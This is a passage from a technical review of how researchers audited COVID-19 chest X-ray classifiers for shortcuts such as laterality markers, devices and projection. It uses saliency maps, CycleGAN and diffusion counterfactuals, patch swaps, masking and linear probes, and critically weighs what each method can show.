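Networks other than DeGrave's also produced maps of this kind. *Inteligencia artificial explicable, una perspectiva al problema de la clasificación automática* (López Cabrera and Pérez Díaz, 2022) reviewed studies that applied saliency methods to COVID-19 classifiers. One of its figures shows Grad-CAM maps for a modified COVID-Net that received whole radiographs. In every example, the highlighted regions lie outside the lungs. The maps that Wang and Wong had cited as validation of the original COVID-Net mainly highlighted the lungs.

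The review also describes a study by Tsiknakis in which two radiologists assessed the maps and reported that the model focused on regions outside the lungs about half the time. In a study by Arias, the maps highlighted regions outside the lungs both when the network was given whole images and when it was given images cropped to a box around the lungs. The network performed worse when it was given only the segmented lungs.

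López Cabrera and Pérez Díaz conclude that the networks focus more on regions outside the lungs than on the lungs. They chose the 18 articles they discuss because those articles reflected the problem, so their sample cannot show that this is true of COVID-19 classifiers in general. The review shows that the pattern occurred in several independent studies, and that some researchers published such maps alongside high accuracy figures without treating the maps as a warning.

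Harkness and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from 25 UK hospital centres. These networks are a useful comparison because their positive and negative images came from the same database. The researchers made saliency maps for Xception, their best design, using Leeds images that it had correctly classified as COVID-19. The Grad-CAM maps consistently highlighted the lower lungs and the margins of the heart. A finer method, based on gradients for individual pixels, highlighted similar areas but also annotations, heart monitor wires, breathing tubes and implanted ports for drugs.

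The finer maps therefore showed small objects that did not stand out in the coarse ones. Even when a Grad-CAM map highlights the chest, the network may be responding to a wire that crosses the chest.

Harkness and colleagues thought the highlighted heart margins might mean the network used projection. In their training data, 83% of the positive images and 65% of the negative ones were AP, and the network wrongly labelled AP images as COVID-19 more often than PA images. But projection alone is a weak cue in these data, since a classifier that used only projection would have an AUC of 0.59, compared with Xception's 0.75 on the UK database.

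They also trained a version of Xception on images cropped to a rectangle around the lungs. Cropping removed the annotations outside the chest, but the maps still highlighted medical devices and other signs of general health. Unlike the arrows a journal adds, wires and tubes may also predict COVID-19 at other hospitals, because they indicate that a patient is seriously ill.

### Maps that moved when the lungs disappeared

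Sadre and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps for the ResNet-50 networks they had trained on the five versions of COVIDx. When the lungs were visible, the maps typically highlighted them. When the lungs were missing, the maps highlighted other regions, such as the stomach and arms, although accuracy hardly changed.

They concluded that what such maps highlight "may be arbitrary", because the important features seemed to depend entirely on the network's input, whether or not that input made medical sense. They were criticizing Wang and Wong's claim that the maps can identify the unhealthy parts of a lung.

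The shift does not prove that the maps were arbitrary, because each map came from a network trained on a different version of the dataset. A network trained without the lungs has to use other parts of the image, and an accurate map should highlight those parts. Wang and Wong had used a different program, GSInquire, so a fault in Grad-CAM would not necessarily affect their maps.

The maps for whole images highlighted the lungs, but this is weak evidence that the network relied on lung pathology rather than the background. A network can do almost as well without the lungs, and the highlighting could also come from traces of the image's source within them.

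The comparison is also limited because Sadre and colleagues showed only images that all the networks classified the same way. This leaves out every image whose classification changed when the lungs were removed, and the lungs are most likely to have mattered in those images.

Ben Ahmed and colleagues used Grad-CAM to test whether their adapted model had learned signs of disease or only how to tell its new sources apart. They expected a sound classifier to rely mainly on pixels in the lung fields and a flawed one to rely on irrelevant regions. The results were inconclusive. They had already cropped the images to a box around the lungs, which left less irrelevant background for Grad-CAM to highlight if the classifier was flawed.

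Saliency maps that agree with radiologists do not prove that a classifier relied on lung pathology. In *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux used one network to segment the lungs and another to classify the images. The heat maps highlighted areas that radiologists had marked as potentially important for COVID-19, but Bassi and Attux still found signs of bias in their dataset.

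### Where the network looked and what it found there

A saliency map shows where a cue is but not which property of that location the network used. Colour over the lungs could mean haze, contrast, sharpness or the texture left by image compression. For example, a network could learn that blurred images are positive because many COVID-19 images came from PDFs at reduced resolution. Blur is easiest to detect where there are many fine edges, and the ribs and blood vessels create many of these in the lung fields. That network's map could then look just like the map of a network that had learned to recognise pneumonia.

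Markers have less of this ambiguity, but the colours can make them look more important than they are. In an invented example, haze adds 4 to a score and spreads evenly over 2,500 pixels, while a marker adds 1 and covers 100 pixels. Each pixel of haze gets 0.0016 and each pixel of the marker gets 0.01, about six times as much. The marker would be the brightest area on the map, although haze contributed 80% of the total.

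Researchers using expected gradients can correct for this by adding up the values in each region. DeGrave and colleagues counted how often the maps highlighted markers, but did not report these sums in their preprint. Their colour scale shows each pixel's importance as a percentile, so it does not show how much a highlighted marker changed the score. The maps are therefore much weaker evidence of how much of the reported accuracy the markers explain than of whether the networks used them.

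### Whether the maps describe the classifier

All of this assumes that the highlighted pixels influenced the output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, calls a map faithful if it identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. It cites earlier research in which some saliency methods produced maps that hardly depended on what the network had learned, and in which imperceptible changes to an image altered the map. A map that looks plausible is therefore not necessarily faithful.

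DeGrave and colleagues knew of a similar dispute in medical imaging, where saliency maps had failed to locate the disease. They pointed out that such maps may misrepresent the network, or may correctly show that it does not use the disease. They suspected the second and tested whether the pixels highlighted by their own maps mattered to the network's predictions.

For 100 images that the network had classified as negative, they took the 10% of pixels with the largest attributions and replaced them with the corresponding pixels from an average COVID-19-positive image. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen pixels. Both changes should raise the COVID-19 score, but the first should raise it more if the maps correctly identify the pixels that matter most to the network.

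According to the figure, the score moved towards positive by up to about 10 in log odds, and the difference was far too consistent to be chance. The accompanying note describes a move towards negative, but the figure's axis runs from 0 to 10, so the note probably contains a mistake.

The test shows that the highlighted pixels mattered more than random ones, which is an easy standard to meet. Random pixels are scattered over the image, and a network can often still recognise the shapes between them. Highlighted pixels are more likely to sit together, so replacing them can erase a whole marker or a stretch of the heart's outline. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* warns that the results of such tests depend on the size of the altered areas and on what replaces them. Here, the replacement came from the positive images and could have introduced their cues.

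*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) tested saliency maps more systematically, using findings other than COVID-19. The method divides each radiograph into a 16 by 16 grid, covers one cell at a time with the image's average brightness and records how much the score changes. It then compares the cells' ranking by this change with their ranking in the saliency map. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

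For gradient-weighted maps, the correlation was 0.20 with DenseNet-121 and 0.14 with ResNet-50, close to the 0.21 and 0.17 that an earlier study found on different images. DeGrave and Sadre used the same two network designs, and Sadre's maps were also gradient-weighted. DeGrave's maps used expected gradients, a different method, so the low correlations do not directly apply to them.

Covering cells is also an imperfect test, because if both lungs show haze, covering one patch may barely change the score even though the network relies on haze. This limitation can partly explain a low correlation. But with correlations this close to zero, a Grad-CAM map is a poor guide to which region would change the classification if covered.

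Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the maps could warn that a particular prediction is wrong. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a network that compares patches of an image with one another, on the NIH collection. They evaluated 303,768 decisions per model at the training hospital and two other sites, in the United States and Vietnam, against labels that radiologists had agreed on.

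Grad-CAM located findings with a hit rate of at most 0.575, compared with 0.888 for radiologists. The low hit rate could be due to poor maps or to a network that used something other than the finding, the same two explanations that DeGrave and colleagues had set out.

The network's confidence gave some indication of which predictions were wrong. Adding a measure of how strongly the saliency map concentrated on the relevant part of the chest never raised the AUC for detecting errors by more than 0.011. For the convolutional network, maps concentrated on that region went with correct predictions at one hospital but with errors at another, so a warning system tuned at the first performed worse at the second.

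These results concern individual predictions, and a doctor who checks whether one patient's map highlights the lungs would learn little from it. DeGrave and colleagues used their maps to look for cues that recurred across many radiographs, which does not require each map to be as reliable. If the maps highlight a marker in many images, it is reasonable to suspect that the classifier relies on it, and researchers can test this by changing only the marker.

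## Images generated to look COVID-positive or COVID-negative

A counterfactual image is a radiograph altered to look as if it belonged to the other class. Comparing it with the original shows what changed. For example, a marker may have disappeared or the lungs may have become paler. A saliency map can highlight the corner of a radiograph without showing what about that corner mattered.

DeGrave and colleagues used CycleGAN, a method for translating images from one group into another, to see what would have to change for a COVID-negative radiograph to pass as one from the positive collection, and vice versa. CycleGAN learns from the two collections without the classifier's output, so its images show how the collections differ. A separate test is needed to tell whether a classifier responds to those differences.

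### How CycleGAN translates a radiograph

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which produces images, against a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image is real. CycleGAN has two of each. Generator G turns a COVID-negative radiograph X into an imitation positive, and generator F turns a COVID-positive radiograph Y into an imitation negative. Discriminator D_Y learns to distinguish real positives from G's imitations, and D_X learns to distinguish real negatives from F's.

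Each direction has an adversarial loss, where E stands for the average over the images:

L_GAN(G, D_Y) = E[log D_Y(Y)] + E[log(1 − D_Y(G(X)))]

L_GAN(F, D_X) = E[log D_X(X)] + E[log(1 − D_X(F(Y)))]

In each line, the first term is high when the discriminator gives real images a high probability of being real, and the second is high when it gives imitations a low one. Training adjusts the discriminators to raise these losses and the generators to lower them. For example, if D_Y gives real positives a probability of 0.9 and imitations 0.2, the loss is ln 0.9 + ln 0.8, or about −0.33. If G improves until D_Y can't distinguish the two and gives every image 0.5, the loss falls to about −1.39.

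These losses alone would let G replace every negative radiograph with a convincing positive one of a different patient. The comparison would then reveal nothing about what had to change. A third loss prevents this by requiring the return trip to restore the original:

L_cyc(G, F) = E[‖F(G(X)) − X‖₁] + E[‖G(F(Y)) − Y‖₁]

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. The loss is zero if G makes the lungs paler and F darkens them again by the same amount, but if G moves the heart and F cannot move it back, every misplaced pixel adds to the loss. DeGrave and colleagues added the three losses.

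The cycle loss may cause F to leave faint traces of what it erases. When F erases an arrow from a positive image, G has to redraw it in the right place when converting the image back, which is easier if a trace of the arrow remains. An image that looks clean to a person may therefore still contain a pattern that a network can detect.

The method doesn't need before-and-after X-rays of the same patient, which hardly any dataset could provide. The researchers trained one CycleGAN on each of their two datasets, and each took about a week to train on a single graphics card.

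### What the generators changed

The generators made both lungs paler to make a negative image look positive, and darker to make a positive image look negative. This is roughly what a radiologist would expect from adding or removing COVID-19 pneumonia. DeGrave and colleagues took it as an indication that neural networks can learn real signs of the disease from these data. Exposure and the depth of the patient's breath also affect how pale the lungs look, so disease may not explain all of the change. Still, the change is some evidence against the idea that a network could learn only shortcuts from these collections.

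The generators also often added or removed laterality markers and annotations. For example, they erased some annotations when translating the Cohen images into COVID-negative ones. They changed the brightness of the image borders too, which the researchers attribute to differences in positioning and projection.

They describe the marker changes as frequent but give no count, although they did count highlighted markers in their saliency maps. The generated images therefore show that these differences exist, but give little evidence of how common each one is.

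DeGrave and colleagues expected CycleGAN to capture a broader range of features than saliency maps, because its training rewards finding every difference between the collections. But a feature that stays the same in the generated images may still differ between the collections, because the generator G only has to change what the discriminator D_Y can detect, and the cycle loss discourages changes that are hard to undo.

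### Average images

DeGrave and colleagues saw the positioning differences described earlier in pixel-by-pixel averages of the four collections. Like the generated images, these averages also differed in their laterality markers and border brightness. Averaging uses no neural network, so these differences cannot be artefacts of CycleGAN.

Averaging preserves a cue only if it appears in the same place in many images. If 40% of radiographs have a white marker in the same spot on a black background, the average shows a grey patch there with 40% of the marker's brightness. If those markers are spread evenly over 20 spots, each patch has 2% of the marker's brightness and is practically invisible. An arrow that points to a different part of the chest in every image would disappear from the average, but CycleGAN could still learn to add or erase it.

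### Did the classifiers respond to the changes?

To test whether the translations affected their classifiers, DeGrave and colleagues ran the classifiers on the translated radiographs and calculated the AUC with the original labels. The AUC would stay near 1 if the translations had no effect and fall to 0 if they completely reversed the classifiers' ranking of the images.

Altering the X-rays to look like the opposite class lowered the AUC, measured against the original labels, from 0.991 to 0.14 for the networks trained on Dataset I and from 0.995 to 0.11 for those trained on Dataset II. In 86% and 89% of pairs, respectively, the negative image altered to look positive scored higher than the positive image altered to look negative.

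According to the preprint, the classifiers reliably assigned the images to their new class. But AUC measures only how well the classifiers ranked the images, so these figures do not show what share crossed the 50% threshold.

The reversal does show that the changes, taken together, had a large effect on the classifiers' output. Which change caused it is another matter. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the marker adds or subtracts 4.6 in log odds and the haze 1.1. Suppose a generator turns a negative image with a round marker and clear lungs into one with a square marker and haze:

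| Classifier relies on | Original score | Marker and haze both changed | Only the marker changed | Only the haze changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | −4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | −4.6 |
| Lung haze | −1.1 | 1.1 | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| Both | −5.7 | 5.7 | 3.5 | −3.5 |

All three classifiers change their prediction when both features change, including the one that uses only the lungs. Only the last two columns distinguish the classifiers, and CycleGAN does not produce the images in those columns because it changes everything at once.

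DeGrave and colleagues concluded that the generators had altered the majority of the features their classifiers used. The test does not establish this, because altering one heavily weighted feature can reverse a score even if a classifier uses ten others. DeGrave told Physics World in an interview that the audited networks had looked at the things the generators changed. The networks must have used at least some of those things, possibly including faint traces that no viewer would notice. One way to check for such traces would be to convert the altered images back and see whether the classifier's original scores return.

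### Building the image from the classifier

*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) uses the classifier to guide the changes, altering an X-ray so that the classifier's score falls. An autoencoder keeps the changes from turning into noise. This is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. An animation then shows the feature fading. Two radiologists used these animations to rate their confidence in 240 predictions, but the study was not about markers or devices.

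A device did appear in *CheXplaining in Style* (2022), which used a generator fitted to a particular classifier. When the method pushed radiographs towards cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), the heart's outline widened in one example and a pacemaker appeared in another. The paper lists the pacemaker among the medically relevant changes, because the classifier had learned to associate it with heart disease. But a pacemaker is a treatment, and an enlarged heart is visible without one, so the pacemaker is a shortcut for a classifier meant to measure the heart.

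When a classifier guides image generation, it can be hard to tell whether a change reflects the classifier, what the generator learned about normal images or a fault in the search procedure, according to *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026). The paper proposes dropping the generator and building the altered image directly from an analysis of the classifier. The result may look less realistic, but for an audit it is more important that the image is close to the original and that the classifier assigns it to the other class.

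### Removing the disease and keeping the markers

DeGrave's test would be less ambiguous if an edit removed the signs of disease and left the rest of the radiograph alone. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, did this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into images by removing a little of the noise at each step. Their method works backwards from the radiograph to noise, then removes the noise again, guided by a text prompt. One mask marks the area to change and another marks the area to keep.

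They reproduced the source confounding DeGrave had described by training a classifier on positive images from BIMCV-COVID-19+ and negative ones from MIMIC-CXR, an American collection. Then they took positive images with boxes drawn around the signs of COVID-19 and replaced the contents of the boxes using a prompt that describes a normal chest X-ray. They left everything outside the boxes unchanged, including the markers. After discarding poor edits, they had 2,774 images that should count as negative.

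| Classifier's training data | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Positives and negatives from different collections | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| Positives and negatives from the same source | 74.4% | 76.0% |

The confounded classifier still labelled about 94% of the edited images as COVID-19, so the area outside the boxes was enough to keep its answer positive. This is a much more specific result than that of DeGrave's translation test. The classifier may still have learned something about haze that the other cues outweighed. Some haze may also have remained outside the boxes.

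Pérez-García and colleagues checked their edits with the classifier trained on a single source, which labelled 76% of the edited images negative. This is some evidence that the edits worked, but a classifier that labels most images negative would also do well on a test set containing only negatives. It would be more useful to compare its labels for the same images before and after editing.

They also tried LANCE, which edits images from a prompt without using masks. In their example, removing the signs of COVID-19 also changed the laterality markers and reduced the contrast. A generator can learn the same associations as a classifier, so an edit meant to change only the disease can change the shortcut too.

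The researchers used the masks to test in the same way whether a classifier relied on chest drains. In a collection of images of collapsed lungs, almost every patient with a drain had a collapsed lung, and the real test set contained only 16 images with a drain and no collapsed lung. The researchers made more than 600 such images by editing out the collapsed lung and keeping the drain. The accuracy of a classifier trained on that collection fell from 93.3% on real images to 17.9% on the edited ones. The accuracy of a classifier that had also learned to outline the drains and the collapsed lung fell less, from 93.7% to 81.7%.

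### Adding devices and changing the projection

The reverse experiment changes the suspected shortcut and leaves the disease unchanged. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) used a diffusion model to add or remove pacemakers and chest drains in chest X-rays. A network trained to recognise the device guided each edit, and an automatically generated mask confined the changes to a small area. The study then measured how much the output of a separate diagnostic classifier changed.

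To test whether this measure tracks reliance on a shortcut, they trained classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the patients with the condition also had the device. At 50%, the device did not predict the diagnosis.

| Condition and device | Patients with the condition who had the device, training data | AUC, test data with the same bias | AUC, balanced test data | Average change in predicted probability after the edit |
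|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 |

The output changed more when the bias in training was stronger. But the pacemaker edits changed the predicted probability by 0.12 on average even after balanced training, so a change of that size is not evidence of a shortcut. The edits probably also altered other parts of the image slightly.

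The figures for different devices are also hard to compare. With fully biased training, the drain classifier lost most of its performance on balanced data, yet the drain edits changed its output by only 0.13. These edits may have been less complete than the pacemaker edits. They changed the output of the network that recognises drains by 0.22 on average, whereas the pacemaker edits changed the output of the network that recognises pacemakers by 0.76.

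Weng and colleagues found that the guiding network caused most failed edits, because it stops steering the image once its prediction flips, even if the visible change is incomplete. They warn that a biased generator may alter signs of the disease along with the device. To reduce this risk, they trained the guiding networks for the medical images only on patients with the disease.

Besides devices and markers, classifiers can use one disease as a shortcut for detecting another. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that adds synthetic disease to a radiograph while preserving its other features. Adding the tool's images to the training data reduced classifiers' reliance on this shortcut.

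Projection is harder to edit because it affects the whole radiograph, including how large the heart appears, so changing only a small masked area doesn't work. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained a model that takes the projection, the patient's age and sex, and the presence of a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) as separate inputs. The model converts a radiograph into noise using the actual values of these inputs, then regenerates it with one value changed, for example from AP to PA.

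They used this to audit ten pleural effusion classifiers, each of which they had trained with a different strength of artificial link between effusion and projection. Switching the projection changed 11% of the predictions without the link and 47% with the strongest link. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers and did not reveal the problem, because the shortcut also works on a test set with the same bias.

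Even the 11% may partly reflect faults in the edits. Xing and colleagues checked their images with a separate network, which detected the intended projection in 99.6% of the switched images but the original effusion status in only 72.6%. Some of the mismatches are probably errors by that network, but others may be effusions that the edit added or removed, and a good classifier should change its prediction for those. Devices were harder to edit than projection, and the network detected the intended result in 72.9% of cases.

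Training on the same images can also help to correct a classifier. In another comparison under the strongest bias, switching the projection changed 59.3% of an uncorrected classifier's predictions. After Xing and colleagues added radiographs with switched projections to the training data, the switch changed 11.5% of predictions, about the same as for a classifier trained without the bias.

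## Changing one feature of an X-ray and measuring the classifier's response

Because CycleGAN changes many features at once, DeGrave and colleagues also edited a few radiographs by hand, changing only the marker or only the shoulder position. They took the idea from tests of language software, in which testers alter a sentence in a known way and check whether the output changes as it should.

Changing one feature of an X-ray directly tests whether a classifier uses it. Unlike retraining, an edit leaves the trained network unchanged. The rest of the image also stays the same, so any change in the score must come from the edit. Edits also tested the saliency maps, which had suggested that markers and shoulders mattered. If editing those features had left the scores unchanged, the researchers would have had to drop that explanation.

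Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues cite an earlier example from dermatology. Winkler and others found that adding surgical skin markings to close-up images of skin lesions could reverse a network's classification.

### Swapping the markers of two radiographs

DeGrave and colleagues swapped the laterality markers between one COVID-19-positive and one COVID-19-negative radiograph whose saliency maps highlighted those markers. The classifier's log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01 for the negative radiograph and fell from 10.00 to 4.37 for the positive one.

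Log odds of x correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The negative radiograph's probability of COVID-19 therefore rose from about one in a million to about 50%, while the positive one's fell from 99.995% to 98.8%. That fall is only about 1.2 percentage points, but it lowered the odds from about 22,000 to 1 to about 79 to 1.

These probabilities are useful for comparing one version of an image with another, but not as estimates of a patient's real risk. Many infected people have clear lungs, so no X-ray can justify putting the chance of infection at one in a million.

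The two original and two edited images cover all four combinations of marker and remaining image:

| Rest of the image | Marker from the negative radiograph | Marker from the positive radiograph |
|---|---|---|
| Negative radiograph | −13.86 (one in a million) | −0.01 (50%) |
| Positive radiograph | 4.37 (98.8%) | 10.00 (99.995%) |

The marker strongly affected the classifier's score, but it was not the only cue. The positive radiograph scored 18.23 higher than the negative one when both had the negative radiograph's marker, and 10.01 higher when both had the positive radiograph's marker. Those differences could have come from haze in the lungs, but also from the position of the shoulders, the brightness of the borders or the contrast of the whole image.

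The marker's effect on the score depended on which radiograph was changed. The two original radiographs' scores differed by 23.86. Swapping the marker on the negative image closed 13.85 of that gap, or 58%, while swapping it on the positive image closed 5.63, or 24%. DeGrave's network evidently did not just add up its cues, unlike the classifier in the earlier example with square and round markers, where the swap moved the score by 9.2 in either direction. The marker may have mattered less on the positive radiograph because other cues there made it partly redundant.

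### Comparison with random patches

Pasting any rectangle into a radiograph might change the score, because it creates new edges and covers whatever was there. To check for this, DeGrave and colleagues also swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size as the markers and recorded how much each swap changed the score. They then calculated an empirical p-value:

p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of random swaps, and r is the number that changed the score more than the marker swap did, in the same direction. For the positive radiograph, none of the 1,000 random swaps lowered the score by more than 5.63, so r = 0 and p = (0 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or 0.000999. Adding one to both r and n counts the marker swap itself among the possible swaps. Otherwise p would be zero, which would mean that no random patch could ever match the marker.

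For the negative radiograph, the preprint gives p = 0.005, which corresponds to r = 4, meaning that four random patches raised the score more than the marker did, although the marker's effect was very large. Some of these patches may have overlapped the marker or changed another area to which the network was sensitive.

The p-value describes patch locations in one pair of radiographs, not patients. It means that a patch placed at random would rarely have had such a large effect on these two images. Running a million random swaps instead of a thousand would make the p-value more precise but would add no evidence about any other radiograph.

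The control with random patches rules out the possibility that any pasted rectangle would have had the same effect as the marker, but not that any bright letter would have. Most random patches contain soft tissue, ribs or empty background, whereas a marker is a bright shape with sharp edges.

DeGrave and colleagues repeated the marker swap with markers that the saliency maps had not highlighted. The scores, about −1.8 for the negative radiograph and 6.3 for the positive one, changed by only 0.01 and 0.09. The p-values were 0.251 and 0.900, which means that 250 and 900 of the random patches had a larger effect in the direction tested. These swaps also put a bright letter from one radiograph into another, so the network did not react to every foreign letter. In these examples, the saliency maps correctly separated markers that affected the score from markers that had little effect.

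### Moving the shoulders

DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the network relied on shoulders in the upper corners of the image by copying the collarbone and shoulder area of a COVID-19-negative radiograph into its top corners. The network's log odds of COVID-19 rose from −11.24 to −4.77, and the saliency map highlighted the shoulders only after this change.

The two scores differ by 6.47, although the figure's caption gives 6.57. One of the numbers is probably a typo, but the discrepancy is too small to matter here. The position of the shoulders raised the probability of COVID-19 from about 1 in 76,000 to 0.8%, which was not enough by itself to change the result, and the network still classified the image as negative.

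This time, the researchers pasted the random patches into the same top corners. This control is stricter than the one for the markers because it also accounts for the effect of removing whatever was in the corners, such as a marker. Four of the 1,000 patches raised the score more than the shoulders did.

They repeated the edit on a second negative radiograph, and its log odds rose from −8.75 to −3.33. Its predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about 1 in 6,300 to 3.5%, again well short of a positive result. The p-value of 0.007 corresponds to six random patches with a larger effect. In both examples, they moved the shoulders up in a negative image. Moving them down in a positive image would have shown whether the effect also works in reverse.

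### From six radiographs to a general claim

The marker and shoulder edits involved six radiographs in total. They show that this kind of network could respond strongly to a marker and to shoulder position, but not how often it did.

The examples were also not a random sample. The marker swap that had a large effect used images whose markers the saliency maps had already highlighted, while swapping markers that weren't highlighted had almost no effect. The average effect over all radiographs with markers is presumably in between. Swapping the markers in all the random radiographs that DeGrave and colleagues had sorted by hand would have shown how much the effect varied, rather than just single cases, and how often the classification changed.

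Other researchers have since made edits on that scale with image generators. Pérez-García and colleagues removed the signs of COVID-19 from 2,774 radiographs, as described earlier. *RoentMod* reports that adding one disease to X-rays without any findings also raised existing classifiers' scores for other diseases. Some of that increase may be reasonable, since fluid in the lungs can look like pneumonia. A change in a score is therefore evidence of a shortcut only if the edited feature should have been irrelevant, as a laterality marker should be.

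### Hiding the lungs from a network trained on whole images

Researchers can also hide a whole region of an X-ray from a trained classifier. Sourget and colleagues did this with networks trained on PadChest to recognise an enlarged heart, pneumonia, a partly collapsed lung (atelectasis), air around the lung (pneumothorax) and fluid around the lung (effusion), but not COVID-19. They retrained networks on masked images, and also tested the networks trained on whole images on the masked versions without further training.

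For all five conditions, these networks did better on images without the lungs than on images of the lungs alone. With only the lungs visible, the AUC for pneumonia, atelectasis and effusion was close to or below 0.5. Better performance without the lungs is unsurprising for an enlarged heart, since the heart lies outside the lung mask, but a network that had learned to find pneumonia in the lungs would be expected to do better on the lungs alone.

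Sourget and colleagues then widened the masks in steps. When the lungs were hidden, performance for most conditions fell little until the mask covered most of the image, and the AUC for pneumonia stayed above chance until nothing was visible. When only the lungs were visible, performance approached the level for whole images only after the visible area extended well beyond the lungs. Showing a rectangle around the lungs instead of their exact outline also raised the AUC considerably. The researchers think the networks may have used structures next to the lungs, and sometimes features at the edge of the image.

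This test is stronger evidence than retraining with the lungs removed. Every image used to train these networks included the lungs, yet the networks could still rank patients without them, so they must already have learned to use something outside the lungs. For COVID-19 classifiers, the closest equivalent is Haynes's occlusion test, which also found reliance on areas outside the lungs.

### Removing the text

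A narrower version of the test hides only the writing on the X-ray. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes software that finds text and other annotations on an X-ray and replaces them with fill that matches the surrounding image. The team developed and tested its tools on 21,862 radiographs, one per patient, from 39 centres in seven countries.

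To find out whether text matters to a classifier, researchers trained three networks to identify a radiograph's projection rather than COVID-19. They trained one on the original radiographs, one on radiographs from which software had removed the text, and one on radiographs with black boxes over the text. The network trained on the originals became significantly less accurate when the researchers removed the text from the test images. The networks trained without text did well whether the researchers had removed the text or covered it.

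The first network had therefore used text for a task it could have solved from the anatomy. This may be because some hospitals write the projection on the image. The finding matters for COVID-19 classifiers because projection was a possible shortcut in the public collections. A classifier could detect the projection from the text and use it to predict the disease, and an audit of heart shape alone would miss this.

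Removing text changes little else in the image if the software works properly. In Selby and colleagues' external tests, the software removed all annotations from 88.5% of radiographs, and another 8.9% had none. It left some or all of the text on fewer than 3%. In about 0.5%, it wrongly filled in part of the lungs because of jewellery or metal on clothing. These errors are too rare to explain a general drop in accuracy.

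### Information that a network holds but does not use

Some researchers look for shortcuts inside the network instead of editing its input. They freeze the trained network and train a very simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the numbers that one of the network's layers produces for each image. If the probe can predict the marker style from those numbers, the layer's output must contain information about the marker.

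A network does not necessarily use information that a probe can find in its layers. Suppose a layer produces two numbers, one that depends on the marker and one that depends on haze in the lungs, and the final layer multiplies the first by 0 and the second by 1. A probe could identify the marker style every time, but swapping the marker would not change the network's score. The probe, like a network retrained on masked images, is a new classifier that can learn from any information available to it.

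DeGrave and colleagues' logistic regression was in effect a linear probe. It partly separated positive from negative X-rays using the output of a network not trained for any diagnostic task.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues applied probes to MedCLIP, a model that learned from chest X-rays and medical text, in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026). They froze the part that processes images, a ResNet-50, and attached 17 probes at successive depths to predict a disease rather than a shortcut. At each depth, they measured confidence as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5. They compared this confidence between patients with and without a chest drain, or between patients X-rayed on different machines.

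The researchers expected a drain, a small object in one place, to affect the later layers, and differences between machines, which are spread over the whole image, to affect the earlier ones. An earlier study by Boland and others had found that pattern with artificial shortcuts. For collapsed lungs in the NIH collection, confidence stayed low until the thirteenth block of layers. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with the condition and stayed below 0.25 for those without it. Among patients without a collapsed lung, confidence was higher for those with a drain.

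Pedersen and colleagues see signs of shortcut learning in these curves, but the evidence is indirect. The largest difference was between patients with and without the disease, which a sound classifier would also produce. Confidence was also measured as distance from 0.5, which doesn't show whether a prediction was right. Higher confidence in healthy patients with drains would suggest that the probes treated drains as a sign of disease only if those predictions were wrong.

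The final probe had an AUC of 0.840 among patients with drains and 0.812 among those without. This small difference is weak evidence about whether the probe relied on drains, because the patients within each group either all have a drain or all lack one, so drains cannot help to rank them.

The data also had problems. Another network had labelled the drains in patients without a collapsed lung, and the researchers found drains in three of the five "no drain" images they inspected. In PadChest, the group X-rayed on one of the two machines had only four test cases of a collapsed lung. That machine's images also had an "R" in the corner, so Pedersen and colleagues could not tell whether an early rise in confidence came from the machine or the letter. Erasing the letter and measuring the change in the score would test this more directly.

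### Could the edits simply have confused the network?

Pasting in a marker, duplicating the shoulders or blacking out the lungs produces an image unlike the intact radiographs used to train the network. The network's output on such an image may be erratic, so a changed score might reflect the unusual input rather than the cue the researchers meant to test.

With source confounding, where positive and negative X-rays come from different collections, the training data contain no negative images with a marker from the positive collection. Any edit that separates the marker from the label therefore creates a combination that was absent from the training data. The same combination could occur at a new hospital, so the network's response to it matters in practice, whatever the cause.

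The random patches and the markers without highlighting are good evidence that DeGrave's marker swap did not merely confuse the network, because those edits were strange too and mostly had much smaller effects. The two scores' movement in opposite directions is weaker evidence than it seems, because both moved towards zero, as did the scores after both shoulder edits, and a network that had simply become less certain would behave the same way. A sharper test would be to replace the negative radiograph's marker with one from another negative radiograph. That edit is just as artificial, but it should leave the score almost unchanged if the network responds to the marker's style.

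The objection applies more strongly to masking, which alters far more of the image. Sourget and colleagues compared the network's internal representations of each whole image and its masked versions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The average was 0.90 for images without lungs and 0.76 for images of the lungs alone. The network therefore represented the lungs-only images as less like its training images, which may explain part of its poor performance on them. But similarity does not reliably predict performance. In the same study, images of the eye with the diagnostically important area removed had a similarity of 0.97 to the originals, which Sourget and colleagues found did not match the pattern of the AUCs.

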